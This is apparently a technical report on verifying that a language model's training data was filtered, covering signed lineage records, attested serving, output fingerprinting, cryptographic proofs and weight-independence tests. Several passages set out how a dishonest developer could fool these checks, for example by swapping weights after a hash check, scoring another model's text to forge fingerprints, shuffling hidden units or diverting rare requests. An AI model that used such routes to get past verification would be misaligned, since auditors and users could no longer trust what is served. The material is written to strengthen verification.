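Whether a stage's evidence is sound depends on the type of evidence. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) notes that systems for authenticating models and datasets assume that the machine using them computes correctly. It presents a way to prove that a particular operation ran and that nothing else produced the reported output. It leaves use with large language models to future work.

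Small doubts about each stage add up. If pᵢ is the probability that record i is false but passes its check, then

P(at least one false record) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If each of six records has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 12%. Wrongful rejections also accumulate. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest stages and the errors are independent, almost 6% of honest six-stage chains will fail.

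A developer who cheats needs only one false record and will choose the stage with the weakest check. If five stages have excellent hardware evidence and the verifier replays 1% of the sixth, a developer who falsifies one block of that stage has a 99% chance of escaping detection. It makes sense to strengthen the weakest check rather than improve the others.

The hardest premise to establish is that each record lists all inputs. A verifier can check a listed file by hashing it, but this doesn't show whether the stage also used unlisted files. The evidence for the stage therefore has to rule out other inputs. It can do so through approved code that can read only what it hashes, a mathematical proof of every update, or replay, though replay covers only the segments that the verifier repeats.

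What counts as an input isn't always clear. Suppose the developer trains 16 versions of Larch and keeps the one with the best score on a virology test. The test has influenced the released weights, although no version was trained on it. Choosing one of 16 versions conveys at most 4 bits of information (log₂ 16), far too little to teach a laboratory procedure. Thousands of such choices could convey much more, so the developer should record how many versions it compared and on which tests.

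The filter causes a similar problem, because a classifier that recognizes hazardous text has normally been trained on examples of it, and its decisions determine the model's training data. A verifier that traced every influence strictly would therefore reach hazardous text through the filter and reject the chain. The verifier has to make an exception for models that select documents but don't write them.

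The developer can show that the starting weights are untrained by deriving them from a seed, using the method of Choi and colleagues, so that the verifier can recompute them. An empty entry for starting weights isn't evidence of a random start. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model. The others may have started from random weights or from an unnamed parent.

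Strictly, the premise about teachers is false for any model trained on recent web pages, because chatbots wrote some of those pages and nobody can say which chatbots. The developer can list only the models it used itself, so it can claim at most that all the text passed the filter and that it used no unlisted models.

### A complete set of records for Larch

Suppose Larch's developer has kept a record of every stage. People wrote the conversations for fine-tuning and the answers that trained the reward model, so there are no teachers. In this table, four characters stand for each full hash:

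| Record | Models that went in | Data that passed the filter | Weights that came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | None (random start from a seed) | 500 billion tokens, `3c07` | `71be` |
| 2. Mid-training | `71be` | 50 billion tokens, `9d42` | `c5a8` |
| 3. Fine-tuning | `c5a8` | Example conversations, `e610` | `0f93` |
| 4. Reward model | `71be` | Rated answers, `a4d9` | `48fd` |
| 5. Reinforcement learning | `0f93` and `48fd` | Tasks and logged attempts, `6b1e` | `b26c` |
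| 6. Conversion to 4 bits | `b26c` | Sample text for rounding, `2e75` | `f80d` |

In full, the mid-training record would look like this:

- Models: `71be` as starting weights, no teachers, no reward models
- Data: `9d42`
- Filter policy: `d0c3`, with a signed hardware report that every document in `9d42` passed
- Code and settings: `17fa` and `8e52`
- Output: `c5a8`
- Evidence: a signed hardware report that covers all the hashes above and shows that the program could read no other files
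- Earlier record: the hash of record 1

The verifier downloads Larch, computes the hash `f80d`, and finds it in record 6. The verifier then repeats the conversion from `b26c` and gets the same file. Record 5 lists `b26c` as its output and two models as its inputs, so the verifier traces both. It traces the fine-tuned model `0f93` through records 3 and 2 to `71be`, and the reward model `48fd` through record 4 to the same checkpoint. Record 1 shows that `71be` was trained from random initial weights, which the verifier recomputes from the seed. If the filtering evidence for all six datasets is also valid, the verifier accepts the chain.

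### The same chain without the mid-training record

If record 2 is missing, the verifier can still conclude that the released file descends from `c5a8` and that the data recorded for every later stage passed the filter. The records for pretraining and the reward model also remain valid. But nothing shows where `c5a8` came from. It could be the result of mid-training on filtered data or on virology papers, or it could come from a model unrelated to the attested pretraining run.

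Five of the six records are sound, but that number is a poor measure of how much of the claim holds, because the 500 billion filtered tokens support it only if the released weights descend from the model trained on them.

A test for common descent could recover part of the link. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test where a trusted authority examines two sets of weights to check whether one is the parent of the other. If `71be` and `c5a8` passed, the verifier would have some evidence that Larch descends from the filtered run, but still wouldn't know what text the developer used in between.

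The developer could repair the chain by repeating mid-training with attestation, which would take roughly a tenth as much computing time as pretraining did. The new weights would differ from `c5a8`, so the developer would also have to repeat fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and conversion, then release the new file. The developer could keep the reward model, because it descends directly from `71be`.

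Other missing records matter less. If the conversion record were missing, the verifier could repeat the conversion, provided the developer supplied the settings and the 16-bit weights. Without the reward model's record, the verifier would still know that all of Larch's own training text had passed the filter. Only the influence of the reward model's scores would be unknown, and some verifiers might accept a weaker claim on that basis.

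### Atlas

The fullest design for such a chain comes from Intel. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that runs alongside a training pipeline:

1. A small program hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage.
2. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the program records its code, settings and changes to the weights.
3. When the stage ends, the program signs a record with a key generated inside the TEE. The record includes the hashes of the records for all inputs that passed verification.
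4. The signed record goes into a transparency log, which is a list that anyone can check and nobody can alter unnoticed. New entries extend a Merkle tree.
5. Before a later stage uses a file, a verification service checks who signed its record, whether the file has the expected hash, whether the computation ran as planned, and where the file came from.

The verifier's policy determines how far back the last check goes. Most users might be content with one or two stages, but verifying a filtering claim requires checking the whole lineage.

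Atlas can represent a filter as another stage, with the raw collection as input and the filtered collection as output. It stores its records in the C2PA format, which news and technology organizations first used to trace the origins of photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* calls the files used to make another file its "ingredients". For example, a dataset's record can list the compressed archive it came from as an ingredient.

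The prototype builds on existing tools: Kubeflow for managing machine learning jobs, Intel's TDX for protected virtual machines, and Rekor for publicly logging software signatures. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a reranker (a model that sorts search results by relevance) based on models such as Gemma-2B. The prototype increased training time by less than 8%. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results reduced it by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary.

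Both tests began with models that someone else had pretrained, so neither chain went back to randomly initialized weights. Spoczynski and colleagues also acknowledge difficulties with attesting GPUs and leave training across several protected machines to future work, but a large pretraining run would need both. They exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which a verifier who suspects a government would have to worry about.

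They also expect the log to expose inputs that a developer failed to declare. This works only if the TEE blocks or records every route by which data can enter, because the log contains only what the program beside the pipeline submits.

The software isn't ready for real use either. Version 0.3.0 of *Atlas CLI*, a tool for creating and checking these records, comes with a warning that the code is unstable and not intended for production.

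### A proposed internet standard

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, covers a longer span but leaves out more of the training. Each signed record contains the hash of the one before it. The chain starts with the training data and continues through the weights, an optional conversion and the deployment to each answer the model gives.

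One person submitted the document as an individual draft on behalf of a small company, and the IETF has not adopted it. It is dated March 31, 2026, and expired on October 2, apparently without a newer version.

For a filtering claim, the draft has several gaps:

- The record for the weights refers to a single data record and has no entry for starting weights. The introduction mentions fine-tuning, but the draft defines no record for it. Larch's six stages would have to share one record.
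- The data record has entries for licenses and for screening against poisoned documents (text that someone planted to corrupt a model), but none for a filter policy on hazardous subjects.
- Nothing in the weight record proves that training on the listed data produced the weights. The developer signs both records, and evidence from hardware appears only at deployment.
- The instructions for checking the whole chain have no step for the conversion record.

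The draft also lets a developer prove that a document was in the training collection without revealing the rest, but a filtering claim needs proof that a document was absent. If the hashes in the Merkle tree were in numerical order, the developer could prove this by showing the two neighboring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. This would rule out only exact copies of the document.

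Sharif notes that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the proposed signatures. Someone could then forge old training records, but a public log that already contained the originals would expose the forgery.

Adding a list of input models and a separate record for each stage would fix the draft's structure. The developer would still be vouching for its own training, so each record would also need independent evidence.

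### Combining existing tools

It may be possible to build the chain from parts that software companies already use, without a new standard. Sun and Evans (2026), two Dell engineers, prepared a talk on this approach for an OpenSSF conference on October 6, 2026. They identify four gaps in current practice: scattered lineage information, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that can be altered without a trace.

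In this design, the Marquez tool tracks which job used which files. The RATS framework supplies evidence about the machines, while SLSA and Sigstore cover how a file was made and who signed it. Adapters turn the training software's ordinary logs into signed statements.

According to the abstract, the combined system can detect stages that are unverified or in the wrong order. This would catch a careless developer who fine-tuned the wrong checkpoint. The abstract gives no model sizes or overhead and doesn't mention data filters, so it is better evidence that the tools can be combined than that they could support a filtering claim.

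### Base models without records

Many developers start from someone else's model and can't produce records for it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who reuse them, and at least 40% of each group named undocumented base models as a problem. To identify a model's base, they mostly rely on its description and the publisher's reputation instead of technical tests.

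Training data is even harder to trace. Only 7.1% of the models studied in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* had labels that listed any training datasets. These figures include many hobby projects, so they don't measure how well large companies document their models internally.

Researchers have proposed ways to infer missing lineage information after the fact. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that standards for listing a model's components will remain theoretical until someone can recover the missing information. Akgül and colleagues caution that a language model asked to infer a missing history may invent one. A verifier can use an inferred parent model to work out whom to ask for records, but still needs the records themselves.

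CoSAI advises organizations that link signatures to plan for suppliers without full attestations, so that they can still verify part of the chain. This is sensible for ordinary software security, where knowing who published a file already prevents many attacks. For a filtering claim, though, the unrecorded part may matter most. If Larch's developer had started from an undocumented base model, it could claim only that it had added no unfiltered text, which would mean little if the base model had already learned virology.

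The developer of the base model could sometimes create the missing records later. A verifier could replay parts of the training if the developer kept the checkpoints, data and code, but could not check the original run if the developer kept only the final weights.

### Records written after training

A signature doesn't show when someone wrote a record. Larch's developer could train first, wait for a verifier's question, and then write a mid-training record to fit it. Repeating the training to check the record is expensive and inexact, so the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* calls for a trusted system or an outside party to record and certify each step.

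A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but the developer may have invented the contents just before then. Two entries in a public log are more informative, one with the commitment to the data, code and starting weights before the stage begins, and one with the output hash when it ends. The developer then has to choose its account of the inputs before it knows the result.

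This still doesn't prove that the developer used the logged data, since it could log the filtered collection and then train on something else. But the early entry prevents the developer from searching afterwards for a dataset or a set of invented checkpoints that happens to pass the verifier's tests.

### Keeping the records secret

A full graph reveals a lot about a company's methods, including the number of stages, the size of the datasets and the models that served as teachers. Hashes only partly hide the datasets, because anyone can hash a public dataset and look for the same value in the record. To prevent this, the developer can add a secret random number to the data before hashing it. The filter's report and the training record must then both contain this same hash, or the verifier can't match them.

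Spoczynski and colleagues protect the contents by keeping the data and code inside the TEE during training, and the developer can encrypt the finished weights before uploading them. This hides the files, but the shape of the graph may still be visible.

The developer could instead show all the records to an auditor, who follows the chain and signs a short statement that the file with hash `f80d` satisfies policy `d0c3`. The public would then learn almost nothing about the training, but would have to trust the auditor. The developer of a teacher model might also be more willing to show its records to an auditor than to a competitor.

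In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditor by showing that a valid graph exists without revealing the graph. Proving that the signatures and hashes match might well take little enough computation to be practical. If the proof also had to cover the training itself, the amount of computation would be a problem, as it is for proofs of a single stage.

### When a filter turns out to be faulty

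Suppose someone discovers, a year after Larch's release, that its filter ignored documents in one language. Every record in the chain is still true, and the verifier's algorithm would still accept the chain. To find the affected models, the verifier has to follow the graph forward from the faulty policy to the datasets that passed it, then to the weights trained on those datasets and all their descendants.

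*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for software flaws. Its signed records connect weights to the data and code behind them, and the code to public lists of known vulnerabilities. When researchers report a flaw in a software library, the system can identify the models whose training or operation used that library. The same method should work for filter policies if each record includes the hash of its policy. *TAIBOM* also stresses that "trusted" in its system doesn't mean secure.

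A fault in the filter is only one reason to withdraw trust:

| What went wrong | What the verifier should doubt | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed hazardous documents | Every model trained on data that passed this policy | Rerun a corrected filter on the stored data, then retrain if needed |
| Someone stole a signing key | Records signed after the theft, or all of them if the date is unknown | Compare the records with earlier log entries and sign them again |
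| Researchers broke a type of secure chip | Stages that relied on it while the attack was possible | Replay parts of those stages or run them again |

Sharif's draft covers revocation only for the keys used to sign a model's answers. It has no procedure for withdrawing a data record or for warning people who use models that depend on that record.

The developer needs the original data, not just its hash, to find out how much text the filter wrongly passed. It can run the corrected filter over the stored collection and count the documents that should have failed. If the fault let through 0.01% of Larch's pretraining text, that would be 50 million tokens, about a sixth of the biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining attack. Whether Larch learned anything dangerous from those tokens would depend on what the documents contained, so the verifier should also test the model.

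The graph shows where retraining has to start. If the missed documents were only in the mid-training data, the developer could go back to `71be` and repeat everything after it, keeping the reward model. If they were in the pretraining data, all six records would be affected. The developer can withdraw its claim, but it can't recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Revocation also limits how much work the verifier can save by storing earlier results. Atlas can start from the last verified state instead of tracing the entire chain again. If an earlier record has been revoked since then, the verifier would miss the revocation unless the system also deleted the stored results that depended on that record.

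### What developers have published

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a complete chain of records from randomly initialized weights to released weights. The closest published account of a working system is probably *SLAI T-Rex*. Its records cover five stages, from continued pretraining to evaluation. They stay with the model, and a central registry holds copies, so the lineage is still available if the registry is not. But the chain has no hashes, and it begins with DeepSeek-V4, another developer's model.

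NVIDIA's signatures on its published models identify the finished files but don't show how the models were trained. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity: signing individual models, linking the signatures of related models, and keeping structured records of how each model was made. Supporting a claim that the training data was filtered requires the third level, plus evidence that the records are true.

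Research on such systems is also mostly at an early stage. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and tracing AI systems. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions. The tools usually covered separate parts of a model's life and rarely combined the evidence from them.

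A model the size of Larch would be a good first candidate for a complete chain. One protected eight-GPU server could pretrain it in less than three months, so the developer wouldn't have to attest thousands of machines. The developer also wouldn't need records from another company if it used human-written fine-tuning data and a reward model descended from Larch itself.

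## Proving which weights answer a request

A complete chain of records ends with the hash of one file, such as `f80d` for the 4-bit version of Larch. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can check a download against this hash. People who then run the file on their own computers know which weights answer their requests.

Most people use models through a company's servers, even when the models are open, and the advertised model name doesn't show which weights the company loaded. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. Some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. Compression or software errors could explain this even if no company swapped in a different model, but customers had no way to tell.

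When the developer keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't hash them, so proving which weights answer a request requires the developer's cooperation.

### Attested serving, from the disk to the user

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a report of the software it started with. The weights usually load from disk after that, so an ordinary report doesn't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from TEEs, explains its solution in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*:

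1. A program called Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the model, packs it into a read-only disk image, and builds a hash tree over blocks of 4 kilobytes. The root hash takes up 32 bytes.
2. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the start-up settings of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. When the protected machine starts, the hardware measures the software and these settings and signs a report. The report therefore fixes the weights before the machine has read any of them.
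4. The serving program reads the weights from disk. A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes every block on the way and checks it against the root hash. If a block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.
5. The user's software checks the report and compares its root hash with the published one.

The user also needs to know that the request goes to the machine in the report, because another machine could pass on a genuine report and answer in its place. *Remote Attestation*, the AI company Cohere's documentation of an encrypted service, describes how to prevent this. The protected machine generates a pair of encryption keys when it starts. The private key never leaves protected memory, and the public key goes into the signed evidence. A program on the customer's side checks the evidence and then encrypts each request with that public key, so only an attested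 machine can read it.

The evidence also has to be recent. On AMD processors, the customer's program sends a random number that the new report must include. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that expires after a few minutes.

Cohere lists measurements of the firmware, kernel, serving software and GPU drivers, but not of the weights. A customer can use these measurements to confirm that approved software is running on genuine hardware, but not which checkpoint it loaded. A filtering claim needs both Tinfoil's root hash and Cohere's way of tying the connection to the attestation report.

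Pinning the weights adds little overhead. The hash tree makes the image about 0.8% larger, and packing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds. With the checks, reading the weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer, which delays loading but doesn't slow the model once it is running.

The method also works with secret weights. The owner packs the image, and users see the same root hash at every connection without seeing the weights. This shows only that the model hasn't changed, which isn't enough to support a filtering claim. The root hash won't equal `f80d`, because it covers a whole disk image. The chain therefore needs one more record, in which an auditor with access to the weights file repeats the packing and confirms that it gives this root hash.

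### A frontier developer's design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for running a model inside TEEs. It distinguishes the model's owner, the user and the company that supplies the computers. The principles are meant to keep the weights secret from everyone but the owner, and the conversation secret from everyone but the user.

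The design optionally lets users check that the program is the genuine serving system. Without this check, users have to trust the model's owner. A filtering claim needs the check, because the owner is the one who might have swapped the weights. The verifier, as well as the owner, has to approve the program and the hash.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover training or the security of connections between AI chips, although a large model may need many chips to answer one request. They suggest, however, that owners of models with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of pretraining, where even the owners can't reach them. This would greatly strengthen a claim that the training data was filtered, because a developer that can't take the weights out of approved programs can't secretly train them further or load them on another server.

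### Swapping the file after the check

A program can load different weights from the ones it checked. It might read the weights file, confirm its hash, and then give the file's path to a software library, which opens the file again. If someone replaces the file between the two reads, the library loads the unchecked replacement.

In a test of their service for adapters, which runs in a TEE on an Intel processor, Li and colleagues replaced the base model's weights just after the program checked them. All 180 answers changed when the library reopened the file by its path, but none changed when the program passed on the bytes it had already checked.

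A read-only disk image also closed the gap. With it, both ways of loading gave identical answers, and the hardware report covered the image. Tinfoil's approach works even if an attacker controls the disk, because dm-verity checks each block whenever the program reads it.

The model in this experiment had only 0.6 billion parameters and ran without a GPU, but the order of checking and loading matters in the same way for a larger model. The hardware reports also showed that the cloud provider's machine had out-of-date security software. Li and colleagues' strict policy rejected every report, so they had to write a policy that accepted the outdated software. A verifier has to decide in advance whether to accept such reports.

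Nobody checks the weights again once they are in memory, so the verifier has to read the serving program and look for any function that replaces weights or adds an adapter while the server is running.

### Checking an answer by recomputing it

A verifier who has the weights can check answers without relying on secure chips. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the results with evidence from the server. This is faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Ong and colleagues put the advantage at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues give 3 to 5 times as typical. (AFTUNE's check of individual layers inside a TEE also relies on recomputation.)

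TOPLOC, the fingerprint method from *INTELLECT-2*, uses the model's last hidden layer, a list of numbers for each token from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities. For every 32 tokens, the server does the following:

1. It finds the 128 largest numbers in this layer, because rounding affects large values least.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through their positions and values.
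3. It stores the polynomial's coefficients, which take up 258 bytes. Storing all the numbers for Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

The verifier recomputes the layer and rejects the answer if too many values differ or differ by too much. In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every answer from the declared model and rejected every answer from a different model. It also detected hidden instructions added to the prompt, and changing the type of GPU caused no false alarms. But the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation was small, so Ong and colleagues doubt that the method can reliably tell them apart on different hardware.

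An unfiltered version of Larch from a separate training run should be easy to detect this way, since its internal values would be quite different. But a copy of the filtered Larch with a little extra training might pass, since TOPLOC has trouble detecting slight updates.

### Why matching values don't identify the author

A developer could have an unfiltered model write the answer and then run the text through the filtered Larch to produce the fingerprints, and every value would match. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, matching values show that a model could get these numbers by processing the text, but not that the model generated the text.

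A company can use the same trick to save money by letting a cheaper model write the text, because processing a finished text takes less computing time than writing it. A developer hiding an unfiltered model may use the trick even if it costs extra.

To find out who chose the words, the verifier has to check how the server picked each token. Karvonen and colleagues do this with Token-DiFR. Many serving programs pick tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

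zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. A number called the seed determines all the noise. A verifier with the same weights and seed can calculate the same totals and measure the gap between the best token and the one the server returned:

gap = z(verifier's token) − z(server's token)

Suppose the temperature is 1, Larch scores "north" at 2.0 and "south" at 1.6, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so an honest server returns "south". If the server returned "north", rounding might explain the gap of 0.2, but it would hardly explain a gap of 5.

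Without the shared seed, both words and a vast number of other answers would be acceptable. The verifier could check only whether the tokens were plausible on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the original's. The check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

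The user or verifier should choose the seed, because a developer who could choose it afterwards might find one that fits a short answer from another model.

### Error rates and costs of Token-DiFR

When honest servers and verifiers used the same seed, they agreed on over 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR could distinguish 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones after 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

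Token-DiFR adds no work for the server, and the verifier processes each answer only once. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detected 4-bit weights from 2 tokens. It needs 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints but, like TOPLOC, can't show which model produced the words.

Results from honest servers can also differ. For one 30-billion-parameter model, using a different serving program caused differences about as large as those from using 8-bit working memory. The verifier has to decide which programs and settings count as honest before setting the limit.

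An unfiltered sibling of Larch would be harder to detect than a compressed model if it matched Larch on ordinary text and differed only where hazardous facts appear, because an average over thousands of tokens could hide a few large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues tested something similar by making the server choose 1% of its tokens at random from the most likely candidates. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average sometimes missed this, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it. A verifier of a filtering claim should apply such scores to conversations about the filtered subject.

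Anyone can already use Token-DiFR on open models at temperature zero, where there is no noise, so no seed to share. But a dishonest company could recognize these requests and use the right model only for them.

### When the verifier can't have the weights

A verifier using TOPLOC or DiFR needs the weights because it has to rerun the model. If the weights are secret, an auditor could rerun the model at the developer's site. Without such an auditor, the developer has to supply a mathematical proof.

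*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes proofs for a small random sample of answers. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and the server records its token scores as it works. An auditor posing as an ordinary user sends questions, then asks for proof of how far the recorded scores are from the committed model's. The system reduces the service's capacity by about 1%. In the paper's example, the server cheats on 10% of requests and an audit of a false answer has a 1% chance of recognizing it, so about 3,000 audits find the cheating with 95% probability.

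Guo and colleagues assume that the developer cheats to save money, and they exclude attacks that require extra computation. A developer with an unfiltered model may cheat far less often. If it diverted one request in 10,000, the same formula would require about 3 million audits.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for single answers that reveal neither the weights nor hidden instructions. Producing one for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU, while checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds. To save work, the system proves only a random sample of the calculation. Under the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work per proof, and the replaced 10% could still contain the hazardous part of an answer.

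The proof must also be about the right weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) notes that a standard proof shows only that some secret weights would produce the output. For a filtering claim, the developer must also show that the commitment in the proof and the last hash in the chain belong to the same weights.

### One hash from training to deployment

A developer could have one model safety-tested and serve another, just as it could present training records for a model it doesn't serve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes comparing hashes from training, evaluation and deployment. A TEE hashes the weights and code during evaluation and again during deployment, and signs both results. To cover training, the verifier repeats parts of the training run and compares the hash of the run's final weights with the hash of the deployed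 weights.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as "Medium" and estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to design and implement. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. They made the estimate in November 2024, so the range ends in late 2028. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

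Some of the technology has since become available. In 2024, confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 worked with only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid have since tested it on a server with eight newer GPUs. It remains doubtful that any of these chips could resist tampering by a government that owns them.

A check that requires all three hashes to be identical would fail for Larch, because reinforcement learning ends with `b26c` and the service uses the 4-bit `f80d`. The conversion record can connect the two. Evaluators should test `f80d` itself, since compression can change a model's behavior.

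Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure record of these modifications could limit how much the model may change in that time. Such a limit may be reasonable for general test results, but it only weakly supports a filtering claim, because a small amount of training might restore some of the removed knowledge.

### Covering every server

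A hardware report describes one machine. The developer could run ten attested servers and a thousand others with different weights, and all ten reports would be genuine.

Users can protect their own requests by sending them only to attested machines. In Cohere's service, only machines that pass the same checks can decrypt a request, no matter how many machines the service uses. Users don't need to know about the other servers, as long as the approved program can't forward their requests to another model.

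A claim about everyone's requests is harder to check. The developer could use attested servers only for users whose software checks the reports, and serve everyone else an unfiltered model. To prevent this, the developer's own apps would have to check reports by default, and outsiders would have to be able to inspect those apps.

Random testing finds widespread substitution quickly, but not rare substitution. If one request in 10,000 went to another model, a verifier with a perfect test would need to check about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding a diverted one. A developer could also divert only questions about virology or only requests from certain customers. The verifier should include such questions in its tests and send them from accounts that the developer can't recognize as the verifier's.

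Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat coverage as a separate problem. A government has to check that declared computations are accurate, that known data centers do nothing else on a large scale, and that no large data centers are hidden. They propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that monitor the data passing between chips
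- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- protection for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

With the first layer, chips would sign a certificate for each computation, stating, for example, that a particular model produced a particular output. The chips could also keep a secure count of their certificates so that a developer couldn't delete one undetected. This layer would cover a whole data center instead of a sample of its answers.

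The chips themselves are a weak point. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected computing and related security technologies. They expect current and upcoming AI chips probably won't be secure enough. External sensors avoid some of these problems but are less precise.

Their proposals also concern operations that use thousands of chips for months. A 4-bit Larch takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and could run on one consumer GPU, so an undeclared server for a few customers would be far below that scale. A whistleblower who knows how the developer distributes requests might be more likely than any sensor to reveal it.

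### Services with several models and frequent updates

A product with one name may use several models to produce an answer. Song would require separate commitments for models that summarize hidden reasoning or shorten a long conversation. A filtering claim needs evidence for each model that can affect what the user reads:

| What the service does | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Sends easy and hard questions to different models | A chain of records for each model, and a hardware report that covers the routing program |
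| Has another model summarize hidden reasoning | A chain for that model as well |
| Lets a small model suggest tokens for the main model to accept or reject | Evidence that the main model's rules determined every token; the small model then needs no chain |
| Reuses stored answers | The hash of the weights that wrote each stored answer |
| Gives some customers an adapter or a less filtered model | A claim that states which customers it covers |

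If the developer trains Larch a little further every week, each version has a new hash and needs a new training record, conversion record and disk image. Users' software also needs an updated list of hashes to accept. Cohere publishes its approved software measurements as signed releases. For its AMD-based service, customers' software can also check a public log of the signatures. A verifier could publish approved weight hashes in the same way, adding each one only after checking its chain.

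Old and new versions may run at the same time during an update, so the list also needs a start and end date for each approval. If checking a chain takes longer than a week, the developer has to delay the update or serve weights that the verifier hasn't approved.

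## Tests that need no cooperation from the developer

Training records, replay and attested servers all need the developer's help. Without it, an outsider can still examine the weights if the developer has released them, or query the model through its API.

### Comparing two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started training from independent random weights. The null hypothesis is that they did. Models with independent starting weights count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs.

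The basic test uses the hidden units in each layer of a model, whose order has no effect on the model's answers. In two independent models, unit 17 of one has no reason to resemble unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so a fine-tuned model's unit 17 still resembles its parent's. The test has four steps:

1. Take the weights of each hidden unit in the same layer of both models.
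2. Pair the units so that the total similarity between partners is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order.
4. Convert the result to a p-value, which is the chance of so strong a result if the models are independent, and combine the p-values from all layers.

Step 3 uses a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and its partner's. If every unit has the same position as its partner, ρ is 1. For independent models, ρ is close to 0.

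The p-values are valid because random initialization makes every order of the units equally likely and ordinary training doesn't depend on that order. Training was therefore just as likely to produce a model with shuffled units as the original, and if the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely. This holds whatever data the models were trained on and requires no assumption about how the second developer trained its model.

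Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 by training on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on, yet the p-value for the two models was too small for the computer to represent. The test did not flag two models as related when they had been trained on the same data from different random starts.

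If Larch's developer had published the pretraining checkpoint `71be` but released an unfiltered model trained from a different random start, this test would expose the substitution. But a dishonest developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units before release, which doesn't change the model's answers. A more robust version matches the two models' units twice, using two sets of internal values that any shuffle should move together, and checks whether the matches agree. Its results aren't exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 independent model pairs and were close to zero for every related pair. It also works across architectures and can identify which layers of one model came from another.

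Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling.

Released weights may also contain traces of the random values that training started from. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described recovering such traces and searching for the hardware and settings that reproduce them, to find out which chips Chinese developers had used. A verifier might be able to use such traces to check a declared random seed, although they wouldn't show what the model learned afterwards.

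### Recognizing a run by the order of its data

Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to link a model to one training run. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each text in a sample of the run's training data, then checks whether later texts get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model should show no such trend.

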